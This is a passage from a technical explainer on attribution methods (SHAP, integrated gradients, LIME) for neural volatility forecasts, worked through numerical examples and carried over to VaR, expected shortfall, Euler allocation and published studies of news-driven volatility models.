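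Averaging the inputs first sets them all to 22.5, and the formula then gives a forecast of 23.4% instead of 24.5%. A random sample of past days works well for explaining why today's forecast is above its usual level. Most days are calm, so for a comparison with past crises the sample should contain only crisis days.

### Calculating SHAP values

#### The exact calculation

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. For $n$ inputs or groups, the attribution of input $i$ is

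$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(S)$ is the forecast when the inputs in $S$ have today's values and the others have baseline values. The example needs eight forecasts, one for each subset:

| Inputs at today's values | Forecast | Inputs at today's values | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.50 | $D$ and $W$ | 34.00 |
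| $D$ | 25.50 | $D$ and $M$ | 25.95 |
| $W$ | 19.00 | $W$ and $M$ | 19.45 |
| $M$ | 15.95 | All three | 34.45 |

Adding $D$ to nothing raises the forecast by 10, adding it to $W$ by 15, adding it to $M$ by 10 and adding it to both by 15. The formula gives these four differences weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so

$$\phi_D=\tfrac13(10)+\tfrac16(15)+\tfrac16(10)+\tfrac13(15)=12.5$$

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions of this kind with three properties. They sum to the difference between the forecast and the baseline, they give a missing input zero, and they are consistent. Consistency is useful when a bank retrains a network. If the new version responds at least as strongly to $D$ whatever the other inputs are, the attribution of $D$ cannot fall. The proof applies only after the analyst has decided how to fill in missing inputs, so it does not identify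 one correct baseline.

#### What "missing" means

With a background sample, the usual approach fills the missing inputs from each background day in turn and averages the forecasts. The results are called marginal Shapley values. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, prefer conditional Shapley values, which fill the gaps with values that are likely given the inputs already known:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid x_S=x_S^*\big]$$

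The asterisk marks today's values. If $D$ is 40, a conditional calculation would fill in a weekly average typical of such days, rather than one from a quiet month. This avoids impossible combinations of inputs, but it changes what the attribution measures. If the formula ignored $M$, the marginal attribution of $M$ would be zero, but its conditional attribution usually would not be, because a turbulent month makes a turbulent week more likely and so carries information about the forecast.

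Jullum and colleagues call marginal values misleading when inputs are strongly dependent, as past volatilities are. But conditional values require a second statistical model of how the inputs move together, and that model can be wrong. Marginal values with a realistic baseline show a validator more directly which inputs the network uses, while conditional values are better for measuring how informative an observation is about the forecast.

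Some pretrained forecasting models accept incomplete histories and need neither approach. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) divides the past values of a series into four groups of time steps and withholds the missing groups from the model. This removes the background sample but leaves an implicit baseline, the model's forecast without that part of the history, which may be very different from a calm-market forecast.

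#### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP obtains the same values through a weighted regression. It finds the attributions that best reproduce the forecasts for the different subsets:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S\subseteq N} k(S)\Big(\phi_0+\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j-v(S)\Big)^2,\qquad k(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the explanation to match both the baseline forecast and today's forecast. In the example, the other six subsets each have a weight of 1/3. When the regression includes every subset, the result is exact.

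We can reduce the computation by drawing only a sample of the subsets, with probabilities proportional to their weights, then computing $v(S)$ for each and running the regression. Jullum and colleagues recommend also including the complement of every subset drawn. Combined with corrected weights, this matches the accuracy of standard sampling with 5% to 50% as many subsets.

The number of forecasts required grows in proportion to the background sample. With twelve groups and 100 background days, an exact marginal explanation requires about 410,000 forecasts. A small network can compute these quickly, so a bank that groups its lags often does not need to approximate the explanation by sampling. With 88 separate lags it must sample, and the attributions then vary somewhat between runs.

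#### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP is faster because it uses the network's internal structure. It compares the network's internal values for today's inputs with those for a reference case, then passes the difference in output back through the layers. At each non-linear step, it replaces the curve with a straight line between the two values. One backward pass per reference case gives attributions for all inputs.

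*Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) uses DeepExplainer, from the SHAP library, to divide a network's forecast among past returns and past trading volumes. The resulting contributions are approximate and are measured from a baseline, the network's average output over a reference sample.

The straight-line rules come from an earlier method, DeepLIFT. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input. An LSTM's gates repeatedly multiply one quantity by another, so an analyst should check Deep SHAP against an exact grouped calculation on a few days' forecasts before relying on it.

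### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together, in a straight line from the baseline to today's values, and adds up the network's slopes along the way. For input $i$, with today's value $x_i$ and baseline value $x_i'$,

$$IG_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the worked example with a baseline of 15, the slope for $D$ is 0.4 at the start of the path, because $W$ is 15 and the last term has no effect. It rises steadily to 0.6 at the end, averaging 0.5, so $D$ gets 0.5 times its 25-point change, or 12.5. The slope for $W$ rises from 0.35 to 0.85 and averages 0.6, so $W$ gets 6.0. Both match the Shapley values.

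The two methods do not always agree. If the baseline is 10 for every input, the baseline forecast is 11%. SHAP gives 14.5 points to $D$ and 7.75 to $W$, while integrated gradients gives 14.0 and 8.25. On the straight path, $D$ has already reached 20 when $W$ reaches 15 and the last term begins to affect the forecast. From then on, a change in $W$ has the larger effect. SHAP does not reflect this timing because it switches each input directly from its baseline to today's value. Neither division is wrong, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective" in a similar example.

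In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

$$IG_i\approx(x_i-x_i')\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system. The attributions should add up to the difference between the two forecasts, which is 18.95 in the example. They total 19.20 with 20 steps and 18.97 with 300. If the gap is too large, the analyst increases the number of steps. This check detects numerical error but not an unsuitable baseline.

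The method takes little computation for long histories because one backward pass gives the slopes for all inputs. The analyst can explain 88 lags separately and then add up the attributions within each group. The Shapley values of single lags, by contrast, do not generally sum to the Shapley value of the group.

Using the whole path also avoids a flaw in explanations based only on today's slopes. If the formula capped its forecast at 30%, as an LSTM's design can, every slope at today's inputs would be zero, as if no input mattered. Integrated gradients would still divide the 14.5-point gap between the calm forecast and the cap among the inputs.

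Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. Other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave new sets of conditions under which it is unique. They also showed that the method can be applied to functions with corners, such as the $\max$ terms in the example, because the attributions agree with those for smoothed versions.

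A variant called expected gradients averages the results over baselines from a background sample. The SHAP library offers it as GradientExplainer. For the two-day sample above, it gives the same 9.5, 1.13 and −0.68 as SHAP, apart from sampling error.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one case. For a volatility forecast, the steps are:

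1. Create many variations of today's inputs, for example by adding random noise to $D$, $W$ and $M$.
2. Run the network on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight that falls with its distance from today's inputs.
4. Fit a small linear regression to the weighted results and report its coefficients.

The regression $g$ minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

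Here $d(x,z)$ is the distance between today's inputs $x$ and a variation $z$, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. The width $\sigma$ sets how close $z$ must be to $x$ to count as near.

That width can change the coefficients, even for the same formula and the same day. If the analyst moves $D$ and $W$ up and down by 5 points in the example, a regression on the four combinations gives coefficients of 0.6 for $D$ and 0.85 for $W$. With moves of 20 points, the coefficients are 0.70 and 0.73, because some variations push $W$ below 15 and switch off the last term. The analyst should therefore report the width and how well the regression fits. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case.

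The original version of LIME switches inputs on and off instead of adding noise. This makes it similar to Kernel SHAP, but with different weights. If the weights strongly favour variations close to today's inputs, LIME gives 15.0 points to $D$, 8.5 to $W$ and 0.45 to $M$. The total of 23.95 is 5 points more than the forecast's actual distance of 18.95 from the baseline, because $D$ and $W$ each receive the full 5 points that they produce jointly. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) likewise finds that LIME's usual weights and the Shapley weights treat non-linear effects very differently.

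A neighbourhood is harder to define for a time series. García-García and colleagues ask whether "local" should mean nearby dates or similar past values, and note that random noise can break the usual relations between successive observations. A variant called TS-MULE alters whole segments of a series instead of single points.

LIME needs a new set of variations for every forecast. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variations to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes. Hadji Misheva and Osterrieder (2023), in *A Hypothesis on Good Practices for AI-based Systems for Financial Time Series*, list computing time and dependence on sampling among LIME's weaknesses in finance. For a volatility network with a few groups of inputs, LIME offers little beyond simpler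 methods. To find the effect of a one-point rise in $D$, for example, an analyst can raise $D$ by one point and rerun the network.

### Attributions, slopes and reruns

At today's inputs, the forecast rises by 0.6 points for each extra point of $D$ and by 0.85 for each extra point of $W$. The slope is steeper for $W$ because the last term multiplies any further rise in $W$ by the large excess in $D$. $D$ still has the larger attribution against the calm baseline because it is 25 points above its calm level, while $W$ is only 10 points above.

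An attribution explains how the forecast reached its present level, whereas a slope measures how the forecast would respond to a small further change in an input. A risk manager who tells a trader that $D$ caused most of the rise should therefore not add that the forecast is most sensitive to $D$.

Slopes also depend on the units. Raising the weekly average by one point takes five extra points of volatility, spread over the week. One extra point on the latest day alone affects all three inputs and raises the forecast by

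$$0.6+\frac{0.85}{5}+\frac{0.15}{22}\approx0.78$$

One extra point on any of the other four days raises the forecast by only 0.18. The latest day has the largest attribution and the largest slope of any day.

Afzali and colleagues add a measure of sufficiency called νSHAP. A group of inputs is sufficient if the forecast stays close to today's in every background case that matches today's values for that group. This can reveal redundancy, for instance when the latest week alone is enough to determine the forecast. The measure is less useful in a crisis, because a group passes automatically when no background case matches today's values for it, and on a day of record volatility there may be no match.

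If a trader believes the latest day's reading is wrong, the analyst should correct it and rerun the forecast. Suppose the true reading was 15% instead of 40%. $D$ falls to 15, $W$ to 20 and $M$ to about 16.9, and the forecast drops by 16.9 points to 17.5%. The latest day's attribution, 15.67, is smaller than this drop because it averages over cases in which the earlier days have their observed values and cases in which they have baseline values. The attribution of $D$, 12.5, is a similar average but also leaves out the day's effect on $W$ and $M$. The analyst should also use the corrected forecast to recalculate the desk's VaR.

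## Carrying the explanation over to Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall

Banks set traders' limits in euros of VaR, so a trader who breaches one needs the explanation in euros too. If VaR is a fixed multiple of the volatility forecast, the conversion takes one multiplication. With normal returns, a one-day 99% VaR is 2.326 times daily volatility. On a €100 million position, each point of annual volatility is therefore worth, in millions of euros,

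$$100\times0.01\times\frac{2.326}{\sqrt{252}}\approx0.147$$

The table converts the 34.45% forecast from the worked example, measured against the calm baseline. It also shows ES at 97.5%, which has a multiplier of 2.338.

| | Volatility, points | VaR, € million | ES, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm baseline | 15.50 | 2.27 | 2.28 |
| Daily input $D$ | +12.50 | +1.83 | +1.84 |
| Weekly input $W$ | +6.00 | +0.88 | +0.88 |
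| Monthly input $M$ | +0.45 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Today | 34.45 | 5.05 | 5.07 |

The conversion is exact because a Shapley attribution is a weighted average of differences between forecasts, so multiplying every forecast by 0.147 multiplies every attribution by 0.147. Integrated gradients attributions scale the same way. $D$ accounts for 66% of the rise in all three columns, so a separate SHAP chart for VaR would add no information here.

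Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Expected Shortfall Regression with Tail-Robustness*, describe the general case, known as a location-scale model. The return is a mean plus volatility times a random shock, and the shock's distribution does not depend on the inputs. In terms of losses,

$$\text{VaR}=-\mu(x)+q\,\sigma(x),\qquad \text{ES}=-\mu(x)+e\,\sigma(x)$$

Simple scaling also requires the expected return $\mu$ to stay about the same. If shocks have fatter tails in a crisis, the multiplier $q$ rises as well, and part of the increase in VaR comes from $q$. A bank that takes its multiplier from filtered historical simulation should check how much $q$ has changed since the baseline date.

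If the position changes, it also needs its own share of the change in VaR. Suppose the desk held €80 million yesterday, when the volatility forecast was 21.05%, and holds €100 million today. VaR has risen from €2.47 million to €5.05 million. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be applied assigns €0.81 million of the rise to the larger position and €1.77 million to the higher volatility forecast.

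### Where simple scaling fails

#### Log volatility and variance

If a network forecasts the logarithm of volatility, its attributions act as multiplying factors. In the worked example, these factors raise VaR from €2.27 million to €5.05 million, but the change in euros from each one depends on the order in which they are applied. $D$'s factor of 1.707 adds €1.61 million if it is applied first and €2.05 million if it is applied after $W$'s.

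Converting variance attributions to VaR causes a worse error, because VaR depends on the square root of variance. In the worked example, the square roots of the three variance attributions add up to 47 points, which would imply a rise in VaR of €6.9 million instead of the actual €2.8 million.

In both cases the analyst should explain VaR itself, by converting each of the eight forecasts in the Shapley calculation to VaR before taking any differences. The attributions are then €1.83 million, €0.88 million and €0.07 million again, whatever form the network's output takes.

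#### Direct forecasts of a quantile

Some networks skip volatility and forecast the loss quantile directly. They train on the check function, where $u$ is the return minus the forecast:

$$\rho_\alpha(u)=\{\alpha-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\}\,u$$

With $\alpha$ at 1%, the loss function penalizes a return below the forecast 99 times as heavily as one the same distance above it. This pushes the forecast down to the level that only 1% of returns fall below. No such loss function exists for expected shortfall (ES) alone, so Yu and colleagues train a second network on a target built from the first network's quantile and the returns below it. They tested the method on simulated data and extreme rainfall, so its accuracy in markets is still an open question.

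These models have no volatility attribution to convert, and VaR and ES need separate explanations. Comparing the two can reveal effects that scaled volatility attributions can't, because scaling gives each input the same share of the rise in VaR as of the rise in ES. For example, if $D$ accounts for half of the rise in VaR but three-quarters of the rise in ES, then a turbulent day both widens the forecast distribution and fattens its tail.

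#### Changing correlations

Suppose the desk splits its €100 million equally between index A, with a volatility forecast of 34.45%, and index B, with a forecast of 20%. If their correlation is 0.3, VaR is €3.28 million. If the correlation rises to 0.6, VaR rises to €3.60 million, although neither volatility forecast has changed. An explanation of the two forecasts alone would not account for the €0.32 million increase.

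An extra point of volatility no longer adds a fixed amount to VaR either. At a correlation of 0.6, one more point of A's volatility adds about €69,000 to VaR today, but only about €63,000 if A's volatility is 15.5%. The analyst therefore has to explain the portfolio's VaR as a whole and include the correlation among the inputs.

### SHARC: SHAP applied to stressed VaR

*SHARC* ("SHAP for Regulatory Capital"; Vadrevu, 2026) directly explains a portfolio's stressed VaR, which is its VaR under crisis conditions. Vadrevu takes those conditions from three hypothetical scenarios rather than a historical period, and intends the method for banks' own capital assessments and the Federal Reserve's stress tests.

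The underlying model comes from *A Hybrid Gaussian Process Regression Framework for Stable Volatility-Covariance Estimation* (Vadrevu, 2026). It fits a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with a margin of uncertainty, to each of seven share indices. Each Gaussian process takes only the date as input and outputs a mean return and a volatility. The model combines these volatilities with fixed historical covariances and calculates VaR and ES from a Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal.

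For the stressed version, Vadrevu (2026, *Forward-Looking Stress Testing Under Macro Scenarios*) constructs a 252-day path for each index, combining a steady downward drift with random noise drawn from the index's past returns. Vadrevu refits the Gaussian processes to these paths and takes the covariances from an average of past crises, such as 2008 and COVID-19.

SHARC applies Kernel SHAP to the last step, the formula that turns seven means and seven volatilities into stressed VaR (SVaR):

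$$\text{SVaR}=\varphi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{7}\big(\varphi_{\mu_i}+\varphi_{\sigma_i}\big)$$

The baseline $\varphi_0$ is the figure for day 1, before the stress. Because the 14 inputs are outputs of the Gaussian processes, SHARC does not explain the machine-learning part of the model.

| Scenario | Deepest shock | Main driver in SHARC | Main offset in SHARC | Stressed VaR | Stressed ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
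| West Asia war | Hang Seng, −45% | EURO STOXX 50 mean | FTSE 100 and Nikkei 225 means | 2.22% | 2.94% |
| Climate damage | Hang Seng, −35% | Hang Seng and EURO STOXX 50 | S&P 500 | 2.10% | 2.81% |
| AI bubble and regulation | S&P 500, −45% | S&P 500 mean | Asian indices | 2.16% | 2.89% |

The attributions only partly match the design of the scenarios, although Vadrevu concludes that they reflect it faithfully. In the war scenario, the EURO STOXX 50 is the main driver in SHARC's attributions, but the Hang Seng falls further. In the AI scenario, the Asian indices are the main offset, even though the Hang Seng falls by 40%. Portfolio weights might explain the first mismatch, but SHARC's governance rules call for a review when the SHAP ranking does not fit the shocks.

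The offsets are harder to explain. Compared with a day before the stress, an index that falls 30% should add a smaller loss than the others and should not reduce the total. Its mean can be an offset only if the model predicts a higher return for it on the last day than on day 1.

#### Do the means dominate?

Vadrevu finds that mean returns drive stressed VaR more than volatility does, and recommends cutting positions rather than hedging volatility when mean returns contribute more than 80% of stressed VaR.

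The published figures make such a share implausible. A 35% fall spread over 252 days is a loss of about 0.14% a day, a small part of 2.22%. The ES figures provide a second check. Vadrevu assumes five degrees of freedom, so 99% VaR is the mean loss plus 3.365 times the scale parameter, and ES is the mean loss plus 4.452 times the scale parameter. Solving these two equations gives a mean loss of only about 0.01% a day for the war scenario and a mean gain of about 0.1% a day for the other two.

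SHAP divides only the change since day 1, and the means could still account for most of it. But the model's design reduces the role of volatility in that change. The noise comes from ordinary past returns, so the scenarios add little volatility. Because the covariances are fixed, higher volatility forecasts also change only the seven variances among the 49 entries in the covariance matrix. For seven equal positions with equal volatilities and initial correlations of 0.6, doubling every volatility raises portfolio volatility by only 29%, whereas it would double if the correlations were fixed instead. Vadrevu acknowledges that the fixed covariances miss sudden rises in correlation during a crisis. A bank should not base its hedging policy on this result.

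A more basic problem is that stressed VaR ranges from 2.10% to 2.22%, below the 2.58% average of Vadrevu's ordinary VaR for the same indices. A stress test that estimates less risk than under normal conditions needs investigation before anyone explains its output.

### Do SHAP's axioms match what auditors require?

Vadrevu argues that four axioms behind SHAP correspond to what auditors require of a capital model. In SHARC, two of them, local accuracy and efficiency, give the same guarantee, that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. This is useful in an audit because no part of that difference is left unattributed. But the attributions add up for any baseline, even a badly chosen one. In the worked example, $W$ adds €0.88 million to VaR when the baseline is a calm market and subtracts €0.55 million when it is a sustained crisis.

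Missingness gives zero attribution to an input that is absent from the explanation. Vadrevu presents this as protection against phantom drivers. But an input also gets zero when it equals its baseline value, no matter how heavily the model relies on it. For example, if $W$ were 15 today, its attribution against the calm baseline would be zero.

SHARC misreads SHAP's consistency property to mean that a larger shock cannot produce a smaller contribution. The property Lundberg and Lee proved compares two models, and it places no limit on how one model responds to two different shocks. Suppose a network's forecast starts to fall once weekly volatility passes 40%. SHAP could then give $W$ a smaller contribution in a worse crisis without violating consistency. A bank that wants larger shocks to have larger effects must build that rule into the model or test for it.

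Auditors and supervisors also need evidence that the model is sound, which SHAP's axioms do not provide. If a coding error halved every VaR figure, the baseline and all the attributions would also halve, and they would still sum exactly to the incorrect VaR.

### Attributing the risk itself

Chen (2025), in *Explaining Risks*, applies Shapley values to a different quantity. SHAP normally divides one output on one day. Chen divides a risk measure $\varrho$, such as a standard deviation or ES, calculated over many possible outcomes:

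$$v(S)=\varrho\big(f(X_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S})\big)$$

The inputs in $S$ vary as they did in the data, and the others stay at their baseline values $x'$. The attributions measure how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of the outcome. A fixed-rate deposit, for instance, contributes to a portfolio's return but not to its standard deviation.

In one example, Chen reprices a call option on the S&P 500 at the end of 2008, using the changes in share prices and the levels of volatility and interest rates observed that year. The option price has a standard deviation of 19.6, of which the share price accounts for 13.8, volatility for 5.7 and the interest rate for 0.1. Another example uses a small neural network to relate Google's daily returns to 12 industry factors. Chen adds the network's error as an extra input, which lets the analysis cover risk that the network doesn't capture. This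 error accounts for the largest share of Google's tail risk in 2023.

A bank that averages several networks' forecasts can also average their SHAP values, but not their risk attributions, because diversification makes the combined risk smaller than the sum of the separate risks. For the same reason, it cannot explain two desks' joint VaR by adding up their separate risk attributions.

### Euler allocation: dividing risk among positions

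Banks have long divided portfolio risk among positions, usually by Euler allocation. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, sets out the method. Each position's contribution is its size $u_i$ times the rate at which total risk changes with that size:

$$\varrho_i=u_i\,\frac{\partial\varrho}{\partial u_i}$$

The contributions add up to the total if doubling every position doubles the risk, which is true of VaR and ES. A position's contribution to ES is its average loss on the days when the portfolio's loss exceeds VaR. Its contribution to VaR is its expected loss when the portfolio loses exactly the VaR amount. Historical data may contain only one such day, so Tasche averages over days with similar losses.

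Tasche's main argument for Euler allocation is economic. If a position earns more per euro of allocated risk than the portfolio as a whole, a small increase in that position improves the portfolio's return per euro of risk. Euler allocation is the only method that guarantees this for smooth risk measures.

For the desk with two indices and a correlation of 0.6, four common calculations give these results in millions of euros:

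| Calculation | Index A | Index B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR of each position alone | 2.52 | 1.47 | 3.99 |
| Fall in VaR if the desk removes the position | 2.13 | 1.08 | 3.21 |
| Euler allocation | 2.39 | 1.21 | 3.60 |
| Shapley allocation | 2.33 | 1.27 | 3.60 |

The first calculation ignores diversification and the second gives each position the full benefit of it, so neither adds up to the desk's VaR of €3.60 million. With two positions, Shapley allocation averages these results. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, tested these and other methods on realistic bank portfolios and preferred Shapley as the best compromise. The computation required more than doubles with each additional business unit, so they switch to random sampling when there are many. Euler allocation is still better for deciding on a small trade because it measures the effect of a small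 change.

Sui and Tang (2026) note in *RiskTrace* that, for risk measures that scale with the portfolio, Euler allocation gives the same result as adding up slopes along a straight line from an empty portfolio. This is integrated gradients with positions as the inputs. They also show that Euler contributions do not add up to the total in seven of the 11 capital, margin and valuation frameworks they studied. One is the Basel output floor, which includes amounts that do not change with the trading positions.

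For the original €100 million position in a single index, Euler allocation assigns all €5.05 million of VaR to that position. SHAP divides the same figure into a calm baseline of €2.27 million and contributions from $D$, $W$ and $M$. Chen's method would instead measure how much each input contributes to variation over many days.

A trader over a limit may need both the Euler contributions and a SHAP explanation of the volatility forecast. If the two-index desk has a VaR limit of €3.5 million, the Euler contributions imply that selling about €2.1 million of A or €4.1 million of B would bring VaR back within the limit. Before selling, the trader can use a SHAP explanation of A's volatility forecast to check whether the breach depends on one doubtful input.

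## What explanations of published volatility forecasts have shown

The worked example has three inputs and a formula that anyone can check. Researchers have applied the same methods to real forecasts, some using dozens of inputs and others using a day's headlines. In *Information Flow and Market Risk* (October 2026), Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski asked whether financial news improves forecasts of stock volatility, and they kept unusually complete records of their explanations.

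### News sentiment and stock volatility

Lis and colleagues forecast the volatility of 11 large US stocks one, five and 22 trading days ahead, using data from 2000 to 2022. They used ModernFinBERT, a text classifier, to rate about 363,000 New York Times articles as bullish, bearish or neutral. They built five daily measures from the ratings, including the balance of good and bad news and the classifier's uncertainty. The other inputs were each stock's past volatility and trading volume, the VIX and a survey of investors' mood. The largest models had 40 inputs.

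ModernFinBERT is a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, but the forecasting models are linear regressions and combinations of decision trees. The attributions therefore trace a forecast back to the classifier's ratings, but not to the words that produced those ratings.

#### Computing and checking the attributions

Lis and colleagues computed SHAP values for every out-of-sample forecast, separately for each stock, horizon and model. They refitted each model five times, and each refit has its own reference forecast. For linear models, the baseline is the average of the training data. For a random forest, they used TreeSHAP, which follows both branches when a tree splits on a missing input and weights them by the number of training cases that took each.

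They then checked that the attributions and the reference forecast add up to the model's forecast. This check would reveal, for example, attributions loaded from the wrong refit. They saved the attributions for all 726 combinations of model, stock, horizon and training window, along with the dates, input values and reference forecasts. A validator with such an archive can redraw any chart without rerunning the models.

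#### Which inputs dominated

Measures of past volatility took the first five places in all three rankings reported for individual models with market inputs. In a random forest that forecast Abbott Laboratories' volatility five days ahead, the latest volatility reading moved the forecast up or down by an average of 5.5 percentage points. The strongest news measure, average sentiment over the past month, moved it by 0.02 points. The order hardly changed in turbulent periods. The classifier's uncertainty stayed in tenth place, and the highest-ranked measure of how one-sided the news was fell from eleventh to thirteenth.

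The choice of target makes this result almost inevitable. Each volatility figure covers the past 252 trading days, so the one-day target shares 250 of its days with the latest volatility input, and any sensible model would rely on that input. The ranking confirms that volatility persists, but it is weak evidence about whether news helps predict tomorrow's realised volatility.

#### Attribution, forecast value and causes

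Lis and colleagues warn that a large attribution doesn't show that an input improves the forecast. In a HAR model that included the VIX, its attribution ranked just below that of past volatility. Adding the VIX lowered the average QLIKE loss for 18 of the 33 combinations of stock and horizon, but raised the average across stocks at every horizon. Adding news lowered the loss for only two of the 33 combinations, and in both cases repeating the last known volatility worked better than the model with news.

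One of their rankings is especially easy to misread because it comes from a model that barely responds to any of its inputs. They built the model to combine five other forecasts, and for Walmart in calm periods the forecast with news inputs had the largest attribution. But the weights on the five forecasts typically added up to only about 0.005, so a ten-point rise in all five would raise the combined forecast by about 0.05 points.

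They also warn that attributions don't identify causes. For example, the inputs from the investor survey are the shares of bullish, bearish and neutral investors, and the bullish share minus the bearish share. A model that adds 0.2 times this difference makes exactly the same forecasts as one that adds 0.2 times the bullish share and subtracts 0.2 times the bearish share. SHAP credits the difference in the first model and the two shares in the second, so the ranking of these inputs depends on which of the two equivalent models the fitting happens to produce.

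The news measures are also noisy. When a second AI model labelled 2,700 of the texts, ModernFinBERT agreed with it on 58% of them, and on only 29% of those that the second model called bullish. A small attribution for "sentiment" may therefore mean that the classifier measured sentiment badly.

#### Pooling several fitted models

A chart that combines SHAP values from all five refits doesn't describe how any one model responds. For Johnson & Johnson at 22 days, the coefficients on past volatility in the HAR model add up to 0.61 in the first refit and 0.99 in the second. If all the volatility inputs were ten points above their training average, they would contribute 6.1 points under the first model and 9.9 under the second. On a pooled chart, this difference between refits looks like an interaction with another input.

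The reference forecast changes too, because the training average moves as new data arrive. A bank that retrains its network monthly will have the same problem when it compares SHAP charts over a year. It can avoid this by running one version of the network, with one baseline, over the whole year. The original attributions are still the right record of why a forecast was high on the day it was made.

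### Phrases behind a text-based forecast

In *Realised Volatility Forecasting*, Rahimikia, Zohren and Poon used a neural network to forecast each day's realised variance for 23 US-listed stocks from only the text of the previous day's Dow Jones headlines. The forecasts run from September 2015 to January 2022. One version used news about the company, and another used general market news.

The network turns each word into a list of 300 numbers. Small filters then scan the headlines for patterns of one, two or three words, and each filter passes on only its strongest response of the day. A final layer converts these responses into the forecast. Rahimikia and colleagues applied Deep SHAP only to this final layer. They note that explaining the whole network can give high scores to the blank entries the software adds on days with little text. They then traced each response back to the phrase that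 triggered it.

Several filters often respond to the same phrase, so the researchers added up the SHAP values of exact repeats. They left overlapping phrases separate, because headlines are short and they found merging exact repeats sufficient. Leaving overlapping phrases separate can still affect a ranking. Suppose "cut to neutral", "to neutral from" and "neutral from overweight" all come from one headline about an analyst's rating, with SHAP values of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and "china" has 0.50. Then "china" ranks first unless the three phrases are merged, which gives the rating change a total of 0.75.

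#### What the phrase lists contain

For each forecast, Rahimikia and colleagues kept the five phrases with the largest attributions. They listed the company-news phrases that reached the top five at least once for 13 or more of the 23 stocks. Most of these phrases concern analysts' opinions and company events, such as "price target cut" and "earnings call", and China is the only country on the list. They raised the threshold to 20 stocks for general news, and that list includes politicians, Federal Reserve officials, inflation and GDP.

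William Kaelin, a Nobel Prize-winning physician, and Reinhard Genzel, an astrophysicist, look out of place on the general list. Rahimikia and colleagues take these names as a sign that explanation methods make mistakes. SHAP may instead have been right that the network responded to irrelevant names.

The counting rule also makes such entries more likely. Each stock has 1,604 forecasts, and a phrase needs to reach the top five in only one of them for the stock to count. All 23 networks also read the same general news, so one odd headline could put a name on the list. The lists show which phrases mattered at some point across many stocks, but not how often or how much. A bank that built a similar list should add the number of days and the average attribution for each phrase.

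#### Whether the phrases helped

The company-news network chosen for the explanation had an 11% higher squared error than CHAR, a version of HAR that is less sensitive to sudden price jumps. A simple average of the two forecasts had a squared error about 4% lower than CHAR's and a QLIKE about 6% lower. Company headlines therefore seem to add some information to past volatility, although averaging alone can reduce errors. Each phrase has half the effect on the averaged forecast that it has on the network's own forecast.

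Averaging the general-news network's forecast with CHAR's, by contrast, raised the squared error by 2% and QLIKE by 9%. Yet that network's list of politicians and economic indicators is just as plausible as the list of company phrases, so plausible phrases are not a reason to add news to a volatility model.

Rahimikia and colleagues also found that a plain count of news items is informative. Some phrases may matter mainly because they show that a company is in the news. A bank could test this by adding the count to HAR, and the resulting model would be much easier to explain than a network that reads text.

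Rahimikia and colleagues' results for company news are more favourable than those of Lis and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Lis and colleagues gave every stock the same market-wide measures and forecast a figure that changes slowly. Rahimikia and colleagues used news about each company to forecast a single day's volatility, which an earnings report can affect a great deal.

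### Explaining how a network measures volatility

Chan and Chan (2026), in *Neural Realized Measures*, used a network at an earlier stage, to calculate the volatility measure that a forecasting model takes as its input. Ordinary realised variance gives every five-minute squared return the same weight. Their network chooses the weights, which must average 1 over the 288 intervals of a 24-hour day:

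$$X_t=\sum_{k=1}^{288}w_{t,k}\,r_{t,k}^2,\qquad \frac{1}{288}\sum_{k=1}^{288}w_{t,k}=1$$

Each interval's contribution is $w_{t,k}\,r_{t,k}^2$, so finding it doesn't require SHAP. On six cryptocurrencies, the new measure lowered QLIKE in all 54 comparisons with the ordinary measures. The average reduction was 7% to 9%, depending on the forecasting model.

Chan and Chan used SHAP to explain how the network sets the weights. The network tends to give less weight to an interval that is much more volatile than its neighbours, and more weight to intervals near the start and end of the day. If one interval has a squared return of 50 and the other 287 have squared returns of 1, the ordinary sum is 337. If the network halves the weight on the spike and spreads the removed weight evenly over the other intervals, the sum falls to 312.5.

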